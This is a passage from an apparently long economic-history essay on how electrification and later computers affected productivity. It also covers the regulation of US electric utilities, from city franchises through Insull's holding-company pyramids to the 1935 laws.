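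When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and simply compared high-energy with low-energy industries across the country, they found no clear benefit until 1930, which matches older accounts of a long delay. National averages mixed the few places that had cheap power with the many that did not. If a fifth of an industry's factories gained 10% and the rest gained nothing, the industry would improve by only 2%, which a historian could easily miss.

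They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or missing electricity, and that the need to reorganise production mattered less than earlier writers thought. They note that 10% of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity by 1895, so inventors had begun adapting machinery early. Long-distance transmission developed more slowly, and a factory's location still mattered until the 1950s.

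This is good evidence against the view that every factory needed a generation to learn how to use a motor, but weaker evidence about the 1920s. The advantage of being near hydropower stopped growing in 1920, just when national productivity began to rise quickly, so whatever caused that rise seems to have helped factories both near hydropower and far from it. The data cover capital, jobs and output but not floor plans, so factories near hydropower could have made the easier changes by 1900 and the harder ones in the 1920s, along with other factories.

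### Which factories electrified first?

In Damron's mill-by-mill records of North Carolina cotton mills, 5% of the mills used electricity and 82% used steam in 1905. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% used steam. These figures count any mill with some electric power, so they aren't directly comparable with the national shares of horsepower, but they show that the industry changed its main source of power in about twenty years.

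Between one state report and the next, steam-powered mills were about eight percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to switch to electricity. Water cost little once a mill had paid for its dam and wheel, so the owner had less to save by switching. Larger mills also switched sooner, probably because they could spread the cost of conversion over more output. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it electrified. This makes Damron's estimates of the gains from electrification more credible, because it suggests that the best-run mills were not the first to convert.

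New mills show most clearly how much existing equipment mattered. Mills that opened after 1915 overwhelmingly chose electricity, while many older ones still ran on steam or water. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only nineteen did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill was electrified. Regions differed in the same way. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

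Power supply also mattered. In industries outside textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electrified than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. The national study found a much longer reach of 70 kilometres. The exact distance is uncertain because the two studies covered different kinds of place and the national one measured distance from the middle of a county, but both found that a factory had to be fairly close.

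Damron also thinks some owners could not raise the money to electrify. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. Most of that difference disappears when comparing factories within the same industry, and only about three points remain after also allowing for capital invested. Corporations were more electrified mainly because they were bigger businesses in industries that suited electricity. Lack of money may still have held small owners back, but these figures cannot show that they wanted to electrify and failed to get a loan.

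Damron's evidence therefore supports both explanations of the delay. Owners near cheap power electrified first, as Fiszbein and colleagues would expect, and owners without a working mill to scrap electrified more readily than those with one, as David and Wright would expect. His results for other industries suggest that established factories also gained less. Electrified factories produced about 48% more per worker than comparable factories without electricity, nearly double the 25% gain in the established factories that he could follow over time. Damron thinks older buildings limited the benefit, but better management in the electrified factories could also explain part of the difference.

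### How much of the surge came from electricity?

Electrification may not have caused most of the growth that followed it. Economists use *growth accounting* to estimate how much of the growth in total factor productivity came from a particular technology. Damron cites estimates, by David and by Bakker and two colleagues, that electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of productivity growth in American manufacturing from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright put that growth at 5.3% a year, so electricity would have contributed between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. Even the lower figure is nearly double the total growth rate before 1909.

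Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, give electricity a smaller role in the growth of the wider economy. They rebuilt the figures for 38 sectors between 1899 and 1941 and took more account of workers' rising education, which explained some of the growth that earlier economists had attributed to technology. They estimate that productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3% a year, down from the 1.7% that the economist John Kendrick estimated in 1961. They attribute just under 40% of that 1.3% to four "great inventions" together, one of which was electricity. Large sectors such as construction, farming and food also contributed a good deal.

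They also tested whether electricity had large *spillovers*, meaning productivity benefits outside the sectors that produced the technology. Allowing for spillovers raised the possible share of the four inventions to 55% in the 1930s, but Bakker and colleagues reject the claim that spillovers from electricity were the main source of growth. They give more credit to the American system of innovation, in which efficient producers readily displaced others. If they are right, some of electricity's apparent effect was due to competition, which happened to favour firms with electric motors.

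A rough calculation from the factory records supports this. The electric share of horsepower rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If a quarter of manufacturing converted and each converted factory produced 25% more per worker, output per worker across the sector would rise by about 6%. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76% over the decade. The two productivity measures differ, and the calculation omits factories that already had motors and moved from group drive to unit drive, which could be a large omission. Even so, the first switch to electricity can explain only a small part of the surge. If electricity accounted for a quarter or a half of the surge, most of its contribution must have come from later reorganisation, new factories, or effects that spread beyond the firms that converted.

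*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014) compares electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. The gains varied widely across countries and industries. The American surge in productivity is therefore a poor guide to what a new technology will do elsewhere, even when factories adopt it just as widely.

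### What "slow" means here

Factory electrification is often said to have taken forty years, from the first factory motor in 1883 to the productivity surge of the 1920s. The starting date is debatable, because most motors before 1885 produced less than one horsepower. In 1892 Westinghouse began selling the alternating-current motor that later became standard, and large-scale power from Niagara Falls arrived in 1895. Electricity reached half of factory horsepower about 24 years after 1895, and its share rose from 53% to 78% in the next ten years.

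A national transition can also take a long time even when individual firms decide quickly. In an industry where factories last thirty years and owners replace one thirtieth of them each year, half the factories would still be unelectrified after fifteen years if every new one were electric and nobody converted an old one. North Carolina's cotton mills after 1915 roughly fit this pattern, except that many old mills converted too. The pace in such an industry depends heavily on how quickly new firms and buildings replace old ones, and this replacement was faster in the growing South than in New England.

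Even if the power supply was to blame, the delay was just as long for the country as a whole. Factories without cheap electricity had to wait for turbines, transmission lines and utilities, which took decades to build. But the cause of the delay affects what we can infer about other technologies, because one that needs no comparable network might spread much faster. David and Wright warned against using this history to predict how long another transition will take, because its pace depends on private and public decisions that nobody has yet made.

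The history of electrification supports assuming that typical established firms will stay roughly the same over a few years. It gives much less support for assuming that new firms, or firms with unusually good access to the technology, will work as firms do today. Over twenty years, the assumption is doubtful even for typical firms, because North Carolina's cotton industry went from almost no electricity to nearly complete adoption in about that time.

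## What did electricity do to firms, markets and governments?

In the United States, building the power stations and networks that factories had been waiting for changed who owned and regulated the electricity business. Small companies that competed within one city gave way to a few national groups, and regulation passed from city councils to state commissions and then partly to the federal government. These changes took just over fifty years, from Thomas Edison's first central power station in 1882 to the federal laws of 1935. Each new arrangement was partly a response to problems with the last one, but war, economic depression and the example of the railways also mattered.

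### Competition under city franchises

Edison's Pearl Street station opened in New York in September 1882. Early stations like it produced low-voltage direct current, which lost so much energy in the wires that they could serve only customers within about a mile. Companies needed permission to run wires through public streets, so cities became the first regulators of electricity. They granted *franchises*, contracts that let a company use the streets in return for promises about price and service.

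As Troesken (2006) explains in *Regime Change and Corruption*, franchises usually ran for twenty to fifty years and set a maximum price in dollars. Technology improved so quickly that the maximum soon had little effect on prices. Cleveland's 1867 franchise for a gas company allowed $3 per thousand cubic feet, but by the early 1870s the company was charging $2. The city couldn't lower the limit on its own, because a franchise needed the consent of both sides and most state constitutions barred cities from setting rates without the legislature's permission.

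Large cities also licensed rival companies. Chicago had about thirty electricity companies in 1892, and Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* reports that 45 firms still had the legal right to serve the city in 1907. Price wars among such companies tended to end in mergers. On Chicago's west side, gas companies cut their price from $2.25 to $1.00 in the late 1880s, but within a few years all the city's gas companies had merged and raised rates by 25%.

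Bradley, who argues against regulation, thinks competition served electricity customers well. The average price of a kilowatt-hour fell from 3.36 cents in 1902 to 2.89 cents in 1907, before most states had regulatory commissions. But it kept falling afterwards, to 1.97 cents in 1917, and better generators were making electricity cheaper under both systems. These averages are therefore weak evidence for preferring either competition or regulation.

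### Insull's monopoly in Chicago

Samuel Insull came to America from England as Edison's private secretary. In 1892 he left a senior post at General Electric to run Chicago Edison, then one of the city's many small suppliers. According to Cudahy and Henderson's *From Insull to Enron*, he began buying the others, acquiring the second-largest company soon after he arrived and the largest in early 1893.

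Insull understood that the main cost of electricity was owning enough equipment. Utilities could not store power, so a station had to be large enough to meet peak demand, and an idle generator cost nearly as much to own as a busy one. A company could therefore save money by finding customers who needed power at different times.

In an invented example, a city's lights need 100 kilowatts for five hours each evening, and its streetcars need 100 kilowatts for ten hours during the day. Two separate companies must together own 200 kilowatts of equipment, but a single company can serve both with 100. If each kilowatt of equipment costs $20 a year to own, merging the companies cuts the equipment cost from about 0.73 cents per kilowatt-hour to 0.37. Real streetcars also ran in the evening, so the actual saving was smaller.

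Insull applied the principle by offering low prices to customers who used power steadily or when his generators would otherwise be idle. From 1902 he sold electricity to streetcar and elevated railway companies, which had been generating their own, and by 1908 they bought two thirds of his output. Alternating current let him send power from a few large stations to the whole city. Chicago Edison's price fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents by 1909.

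Insull also kept competitors out by controlling who could buy equipment. In the late 1890s, Chicago politicians tried to make him pay to stop the city from licensing a rival. When he refused, the council gave a fifty-year franchise to a new company, Commonwealth Electric. The politicians then discovered that Insull had quietly obtained the exclusive right to buy from every American manufacturer of electrical equipment. He bought Commonwealth Electric for $50,000, and in 1907 he merged his own company into it to take advantage of its long franchise. The combined company, Commonwealth Edison, supplied almost all of Chicago.

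### Insull's case for state commissions

In 1898 Insull told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, that competition frightened investors and forced companies to pay more for capital. He proposed giving one company in each area the exclusive right to supply electricity. In return, a public body would set the company's prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald, 1958) reports that this insistence on public control shocked Insull's contemporaries.

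Few executives supported Insull until they began to see public ownership as the alternative. The number of city-owned electricity systems grew from about 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 a decade later. In 1907 the association endorsed regulation by state commissions. The same year, a study by the National Civic Federation, an alliance of business, labour and academic figures, recommended "legalized and regulated monopoly". Insull had worked on both the association's report and the Federation's. The economist John Commons, an investigator for the Federation's study, drafted the Wisconsin law that became a model for other states. Massachusetts had regulated electricity since 1887, but hardly any state followed for twenty years. Bradley's list shows 33 commissions by 1915, including one in the District of Columbia.

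A commission's basic calculation, in simplified form, was:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × value of the plant)

A company with operating costs of $6 million, a plant worth $50 million and an allowed return of 7% could therefore collect $9.5 million a year from its customers. The commission had to judge whether the costs were genuine and what the plant was worth, and companies could mislead it on both.

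### Why did the states step in?

Historians and economists disagree about why commissions spread. The mainstream view, as Giberson calls it in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, is that commissions protected the public. In this view, electricity supply was a *natural monopoly*, meaning that one company could serve an area more cheaply than several. Competition was therefore wasteful, and somebody had to stop the surviving company from overcharging.

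The economist Gregg Jarrell argued in 1978 that regulation served the companies instead. He found that states where electricity was already cheap tended to adopt commissions earlier, and that prices then fell more slowly there than elsewhere. Economists call it *capture* when an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it to protect profits.

Insull argued that state regulation would lower utilities' cost of capital. Hausman and Neufeld (2002) tested this in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, using data on utility bonds from 1910 to 1919. They found that companies in regulated states did borrow more cheaply, but only slightly. Executives may still have supported commissions because they hoped to save more.

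Another explanation for state regulation is corruption in city politics. A company that needs ten cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its plant and running costs won't build for less. Once it has built, it can't move the plant to another city, so if running costs are three cents, it would rather operate at four cents than shut down. A dishonest council can exploit this by threatening to cut the price or license a rival unless the company pays a bribe. A distant state commission that met in public and kept records might be harder to bribe and less inclined to make such threats. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that this explanation fitted the pattern of adoption better than a scramble for monopoly profits. States with more generating capacity per person, and so more investment at risk, adopted state regulation earlier.

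Capture and protection from corrupt councils could both lead to higher prices, so prices can't easily show which mattered more. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, looked at investment instead. If commissions protected companies from dishonest councils, companies should have built more. If commissions let them exploit a monopoly, they should have charged more, sold less and needed fewer generators. Lyon and Wilson used state figures at five-year intervals from 1902 to 1937. In words, their basic equation is:

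new capacity ÷ existing capacity = δ × (1 if state regulation is in force, otherwise 0) + growth of cities and industry + existing capacity and its use + state effect + year effect + error

The coefficient δ is the effect of regulation after allowing for the other factors. The estimate was −0.46, which means that capacity grew by 46 percentage points less over five years than it would have without a state commission. Average growth in states without a commission was about 120%.

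This supports capture, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate is only marginally significant, and without the state effects it shrinks to −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. A version that lets the effect vary with population growth gives clearer results, with the largest reductions in the fastest-growing states. It implies that the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937 without regulation, a large effect to infer from a comparison with the few states that still had no commission in the later years. The evidence on output also conflicts. Hausman and Neufeld found that output was higher in regulated states, while Lyon and Wilson found that it grew more slowly after regulation.

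The explanations are easier to reconcile if legislators created commissions to escape corrupt councils, but the commissions later favoured the companies. Troesken argues that every way of governing utilities produces its own kind of corruption, which worsens until voters will no longer tolerate it. In Illinois, for example, Insull gave $125,000 in cash in 1926 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the state commission that regulated Insull's companies. Insull's biographer attributes the gift mainly to his dislike of Smith's opponent, but the Senate refused to let Smith take his seat.

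### How a holding company worked

A *holding company* exists to own controlling shares in other companies. In the electricity industry, it typically controlled several *operating companies*, which ran the power stations and served customers. Insull formed his main holding company, Middle West Utilities, in 1912 to buy suppliers outside Chicago. By the mid-1920s it served 32 states.

A small-town utility could rarely borrow on good terms or employ specialist engineers. A holding company could provide both, and could plan a network across a whole region. But the arrangement also let promoters control enormous assets with very little of their own money, because bonds and most preferred stock carried no vote. *Preferred stock* pays a fixed dividend before the owners of ordinary, or *common*, stock receive anything.

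In the invented pyramid below, every company raises 50% of its money from bonds paying 5%, 30% from preferred stock paying 6%, and 20% from common stock, which carries all the votes. We treat half the common stock as enough for control. Each company pays out all its profit, and each of the upper two owns only shares in the company below it.

| Millions of dollars | Operating companies | Holding company | Top company |
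|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Common stock | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Half the common stock | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Income in a normal year | 60 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Owed on bonds and preferred stock | 43 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| Left for common stock | 17 | 4.2 | 1.67 |
| Income after revenue falls 6% | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Left for common stock, or shortfall | 8 | −0.3 | −0.43 |

A promoter with $1 million in the top company controls utilities worth $1 billion, and in a normal year earns about 84% on that stake. The last two rows show the danger when revenue falls. The operating companies' revenue drops from $150 million to $141 million, which cuts their income from $60 million to $51 million because their running costs stay at $90 million. They can still pay everything they owe. The holding company can pay its bondholders but not the full preferred dividend, so it pays nothing on its common stock.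 The top company then has no income and defaults on its bonds.

Real pyramids could be nearly as steep. In 1931 investors controlled five systems through common stock worth less than 1% of the systems' assets, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. By 1929 utilities that belonged to holding companies generated over 82% of all privately produced electricity, and the three largest groups accounted for more than 45%. The SEC later had the job of breaking up the pyramids.

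### Why state commissions could not control them

Legally, a company that merely owned shares in a utility was not a utility, so state commissions had no general power over it. They could regulate the operating company in their own state, but the parent was often based elsewhere and could make money in ways that were hard to detect by examining the operating company alone.

One way was to charge the operating companies for engineering, accounting and management. The SEC report cites profits on these services of between 50% and more than 300% of their cost. If a holding company charged $2 million for work that cost it $1 million, the operating company could include the whole bill in its costs, and customers would pay the extra $1 million if the commission accepted it. To prove that the charge was excessive, the commission needed to know what the work had cost the holding company.

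The courts restricted the states further. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of electricity sold wholesale across a state border. By 1935 the Court had also struck down nearly 200 economic regulations for interfering with property or contracts. The commissions had suited companies that each operated within a single state, but within twenty years of the Wisconsin law the largest companies had outgrown them. Laws on AI developers could face the same problem if the companies they name become subsidiaries of larger ones.

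### The collapse of Insull's companies

The Depression hurt electricity companies far less than it hurt most businesses. Their revenue fell by only 6%, compared with 63% for manufacturers. But in the example above, a 6% fall was enough to ruin the top of a pyramid, and Insull had made his own pyramid riskier shortly before the crash. In 1928 he learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, was buying large amounts of stock in his companies. Fearing a takeover, Insull created two more holding companies on top of the existing ones. In 1930 he agreed to buy Eaton's shares for $56 million, borrowing much of the money from banks.

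The loans were secured on stock in Insull's own companies, so he had to pledge more stock whenever its price dropped. Share prices fell sharply after Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and by the end of the year he had nothing left to pledge. His bankers took control, and he resigned in June 1932.

Cudahy and Henderson write that the collapse "wiped out the holdings" of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, but a later calculation that they cite puts investors' losses at about 24%. By 1946, when the reorganisations were complete, investors had lost $638 million of the $2.6 billion of Insull securities that the public had held. Almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts, as expected from the pyramid structure. People who had put all their savings into the top companies did much worse than the average. Other groups also failed, and 53 utility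 holding companies went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936.

Federal and state prosecutors tried Insull three times for fraud and related offences but failed to convict him. The acquittals suggest that much of what he had done was legal at the time, though they don't show that his companies were sound.

### The laws of 1935 and public power

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 targeted the pyramids. Holding companies that operated across several states had to register with the SEC and get its approval to issue securities or buy other companies. They could no longer borrow from their own utilities and had to provide services to those utilities at cost. The most controversial section, known as the "death sentence", generally limited each group to a single connected system in one region and required it to remove unnecessary layers of ownership. The industry fought the bill, and a Senate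 committee found that one executive had paid for a thousand telegrams to a congressman in the names of people who had not sent them.

The SEC had largely finished the reorganisation by 1952. Three groups that had controlled about half the country's generation became roughly 45 regional, state or local companies. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1927 that states could not regulate wholesale sales between states, and a companion law, the Federal Power Act, gave a federal commission that authority. State commissions continued to set the prices that households and businesses paid.

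The federal government also began to supply electricity itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933, built dams and sold cheap power from them. The Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935, lent money for power lines in the countryside, mostly to farmer-owned cooperatives. Private companies had found scattered farms unprofitable to serve, and in 1935, more than half a century after the Pearl Street station opened, over 90% of American farms still had no power from a central station.

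### How much of this was due to electricity?

Changes in electrical technology are a good explanation for why city regulation failed. With alternating current and larger generators, power was cheapest to produce in quantities far beyond what an ordinary town could use. Lyon and Wilson calculate that by 1917 an efficient power station could serve about a third of the population of an average state. A franchise with one city was a poor way to regulate a company that supplied fifty.

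The technology explains less about why Americans chose commissions. They already had a model in railway regulation. About thirty states had created railway commissions by 1906, though most were weak, and Congress had begun regulating interstate railways in 1887. Wisconsin extended its railway commission to cover electricity. State regulation of insurance and securities also spread between 1907 and 1913, which suggests that broader reform politics were part of the cause. Without the railways, states might still have regulated electricity, but probably later or in a different form.

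The First World War affected how holding companies raised money. Insull ran the Illinois State Council of Defense, which sold over $1.3 billion of war bonds to the public. After the war he kept its publicity staff and used similar methods to sell utility shares. The number of people in Illinois who owned utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 by 1921. As a result, many voters had a personal reason to be angry when the companies collapsed. The war also left the government with a power project at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

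The Depression probably determined how severe the 1935 laws were. Some federal action was likely even before the crash, because critics had been attacking the "power trust" since the mid-1920s and the Senate had ordered a full investigation in 1928. But even after the Insull collapse, the House of Representatives at first voted in 1935 to regulate the holding companies without breaking them up, and the "death sentence" barely got through Congress. It would probably have failed in a prosperous year. The general securities laws of 1933 and 1934 owed even more to the crash, and Congress might well have passed them even if Insull had never gone into electricity.

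### Different owners in Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain also began with many local electricity suppliers, some owned by private companies and others by town councils. The Central Electricity Board, the public corporation that built the national grid after 1926, bought power in bulk and resold it. It chose the most efficient stations to supply the grid, but the companies and councils kept their stations and customers. The government did not take over the whole industry until 1948, as part of a programme that also included coal and the railways. By then the grid had run for more than a decade under mixed ownership, so the technology did not require nationalisation.

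The Soviet government chose state ownership from the start. Its 1920 electrification plan, known by the Russian abbreviation GOELRO, called for thirty regional power stations within ten to fifteen years. Lenin described communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. The state owned the stations and decided which industries they would supply, so it did not need shareholders, as Insull did, or a commission to restrain a private owner like him.

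Engineers in all three countries nevertheless built large stations and joined them with high-voltage lines, and customers normally had a single local supplier. The cost of power stations and wires seems to have pushed every country towards monopoly and some form of public control, but it left much room for disagreement over who should own the system and who should profit from it. Someone in 1890 who understood the engineering perfectly might have predicted the networks, but would also have needed to know about a revolution and two world wars to predict who would own them.

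### What stayed the same

In the United States, the limited company survived all these changes. Its shareholders can lose only what they have invested, which made a tall pyramid an attractive gamble for the people at the top. Congress restricted how utilities could use limited companies but left them available to everyone else. But control within large companies had shifted. Insull preferred a thousand small investors to four large ones because the small ones could not easily unite against him. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the same separation of ownership from control across big business.

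Private property also survived. The 1935 act forced holding companies to part with their utilities but did not confiscate them, and private companies kept supplying most American electricity. The manufacturers who bought the power also remained private. They rearranged their factories, as Devine and Damron show, without needing a new kind of owner or new contract law.

The courts kept their role, but their interpretation of the law changed. Judges enforced city franchises in the 1890s and limited the states' authority in 1927. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of the holding companies, a degree of federal control that it would probably have rejected twenty years earlier.

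The United States kept the same constitution and the same division between federal and state governments. But government took on work that few people would have expected of it in 1882, including setting private companies' prices, approving their bonds and running its own power stations. A correct prediction in 1882 that the country would still have a Congress, courts and companies in 1935 would have been little help in predicting who would control the electricity supply.

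## Did computers reorganise work in the same way?

Large American companies bought computers for years before seeing much benefit, and those that gained most seem to have changed how their people worked. Computers also helped companies outsource work and helped a few become very large, while most company and employment law stayed the same. The surge in productivity that followed was probably less uniform than the one in the 1920s, and economists still disagree about how much of it computers caused.

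### Solow's puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports the figures. Output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, but by only 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988. Growth slowed further, to 0.8% a year, from 1988 to 1996, as computers were reaching ordinary desks. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year in those last eight years.

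Some economists blamed the statistics, which can miss improvements in quality and choice. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel offered a simpler version of this second view, that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. He estimated that from 1987 to 1993 hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and its stock grew by 17% a year, which added 0.15 percentage points (0.9% × 17%) to annual growth. Software added about 0.11 points. David accepted that this might well be right, but a small positive contribution can't explain why total factor productivity growth collapsed. He preferred a third explanation, that the economy was partway through a long and costly reorganisation like the one that followed the dynamo.

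Productivity growth then picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity* puts it at 2.7% a year from 1995 to 2000, roughly double the average of the previous 25 years. They call this multifactor (or total factor) productivity, but the number fits David's figures for output per hour much better. David was still cautious in January 2000, when most academic economists thought the improvement might only reflect a boom.

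### Returns that grew with time

National figures can't show whether the firms that bought the computers were the ones that improved. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in the published *Computing Productivity*, therefore followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, before the national revival. Their data on computers came from a survey company that interviewed information systems managers at about 25,000 sites and put a market value on each piece of hardware. Brynjolfsson and Hitt matched these values with the firms' published accounts. In words, their basic equation is:

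output growth that labour and other capital do not explain = β × growth in computer capital + error

The coefficient β is the percentage by which output rises when a firm has 1% more computer capital. Computers accounted for about 1% of the firms' costs, so a β of 0.01 means that a dollar spent on using computers produced about a dollar of output, as we would expect from an ordinary investment.

Over one-year intervals, β was about 0.01, but it was higher over longer intervals. In one version of the calculation, it rose from 0.009 over one year to 0.044 over seven, or more than four dollars of output for each dollar of computing. The published paper reports contributions up to five times greater over five to seven years than over one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the difference came from changes in training, procedures and responsibilities that took firms several years to make.

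They cite a wholesaler that installed a computerised inventory system and then changed how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm needed far less stock of each product, but it used the savings to carry more products, so its total inventory hardly changed and did not reflect the improvement.

The study has weaknesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitt did not observe the reorganisation directly in these data. Their measure of computers left out software, telecommunications equipment and technical staff, so some of the apparent return on hardware came from those. Most banks and insurers were missing, although they used computers heavily. When they allowed for measurement errors and for firms buying computers in response to good or bad years, the short-run returns came out higher, which made the rise over time less clear. In the study's favour, the returns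 to research spending did not rise with the interval in the same way, which counts against the idea that ambitious firms were simply spending more on everything new.

David and Wright suggest one reason why computers needed so much adjustment. Toolmakers had eventually built electric motors into machines with particular uses, but the computer industry settled on an all-purpose personal computer. Firms buying one in 1990 had to work out how to fit it to their own tasks.

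### Decisions and skills

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) asked whether computers, new ways of organising work, and new products and services were *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when a firm also has the others. In an invented example, computers alone raise a firm's output by 2%, giving staff more authority raises it by 1%, and doing both raises it by 6%. A firm that tried only one of these changes would see little reason to go further.

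They found evidence of this in what firms adopted and how productive those firms were. Firms that made these changes also tended to use more skilled labour, and computers raised the demand for skill more in firms that had also reorganised. Firms that used computers heavily typically let employees make more decisions and relied more on their skills. This makes sense, because up-to-date sales figures are more useful to a shop manager who is allowed to order stock.

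The evidence on skill is more consistent for computers than for electricity, where the factory and census studies disagree about who gained. But it comes from comparing firms, and a well-managed firm might buy computers, train its staff and trust them with decisions without any of these causing the others. Computers can also centralise control, and many companies used them to time every call in a call centre from head office.

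### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort productivity statistics if it takes years and costs money. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a new general-purpose technology first makes productivity look worse than it is and later makes it look better than it is. Accountants record a new computer as an asset, but they usually treat the cost of redesigning jobs around it as an everyday expense. The firm therefore appears to produce less with the same workers.

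Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's 2019 brief on the J-curve describes a company that moves its customers to online ordering. Suppose it has 100 workers, and for two years ten of them stop producing goods to design the new procedures and train everyone else. The numbers below are invented, and the company's other equipment stays the same.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
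| Workers producing goods | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers reorganising the firm | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods per producing worker | $100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 | $110,000 |
| Measured output | $10.0m | $9.0m | $9.45m | $11.0m |
| Unmeasured investment | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m | $0 |
| Measured and unmeasured output | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.45m | $11.0m |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $94,500 | $110,000 |

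Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although the workers produce as much as before once we count the new procedures. In the third year it rises by 16%, while full output rises by only 5%. The final figure also overstates the gain, because the company now uses procedures that cost $2 million to build and don't appear in its accounts. If financing and maintaining them costs $400,000 a year, the true gain since the start is 6% rather than 10%.

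For a whole economy, Syverson's 2022 presentation *The Productivity J-Curve* gives a formula that says in words:

true productivity growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here η is hidden investment as a share of all output, and the formula assumes that the stock of hidden assets grows as fast as other capital. Suppose η is 5%, measured growth is 1% and capital grows by 5% a year. While hidden investment grows by 15% a year, true productivity growth is 1.45%. Once hidden investment stops growing, true growth is 0.7%, so measured growth is too high. A large amount of hidden investment therefore causes no error if it grows steadily. Syverson finds this roughly true of research and development.

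Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden investment from share prices because it can't be observed directly. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, some of the difference may be the value of its methods and training. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10 for their main estimates. On that assumption, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Software accounted for most of the difference.

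That estimate depends heavily on the $10 figure, which implies $9 of hidden assets for every dollar of computers. A figure of $2 would imply only $1. Share prices also rise when investors expect monopoly profits or become too optimistic, as they did in the late 1990s. The J-curve convincingly explains how the statistics could go wrong, but the size of the error is much less certain.

The pattern may also be largely American. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied a similar method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. After correcting for investment in software, research and organisation, they found that official figures understated American productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, but understated growth in France, Germany, Britain and Japan by much less. They think that European and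 Japanese firms used software that American firms had paid to develop, and were reluctant to reorganise on the same scale. The comparison is rough because they had to estimate each firm's software from industry averages. Still, the result contrasts with electricity, which British and Japanese factories eventually used about as widely as American ones.

### Where the firm ends

Computers did more than electric motors to change what a company did itself and what it bought from others. A firm that can send drawings, orders and stock figures instantly can more easily leave work to a supplier it rarely visits. Many companies stopped running their own payroll, call centres and computer systems. Apple designs its phones in California and leaves most of the assembly to contractors in Asia. Global supply chains also grew because of cheap container shipping, lower tariffs and China's entry into the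 World Trade Organization in 2001, which had little to do with computers.

Platform companies went further. Bounfour and colleagues date the rise of firms such as Uber and Airbnb to the early 2010s. Uber's software finds the passenger, sets the fare, takes the payment and collects driver ratings, but in most places the company neither owns the car nor employs the driver. In Coase's terms, software had made contracting with very large numbers of strangers cheap.

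From the early 1980s onwards, the largest companies took a growing share of sales in most parts of the American economy, although Coase's theory might lead us to expect smaller firms. Software probably contributed, since an inventory system costs a great deal to write but little to extend to another thousand shops. Other causes, such as mergers and weaker antitrust enforcement, are hard to rule out. A company could also outsource much of its work while its sales grew, so whether firms got bigger or smaller depends on whether we count employees or revenue.

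### Which laws changed, and when?

Most of the basic arrangements for owning companies and employing people survived the spread of computers. Amazon and Uber are limited companies with shareholders, as Insull's utilities were, and most people in rich countries still work for an employer under a contract their grandparents would recognise. David thought a general-purpose technology needs changes that typically take decades, including new forms of legal property and new regulation.

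Some laws came sooner than that. The web opened to the public in the early 1990s. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and in 1998 it adapted copyright law to digital copying. Online services wanted the first law and copyright owners wanted much of the second, so both had organised support from business.

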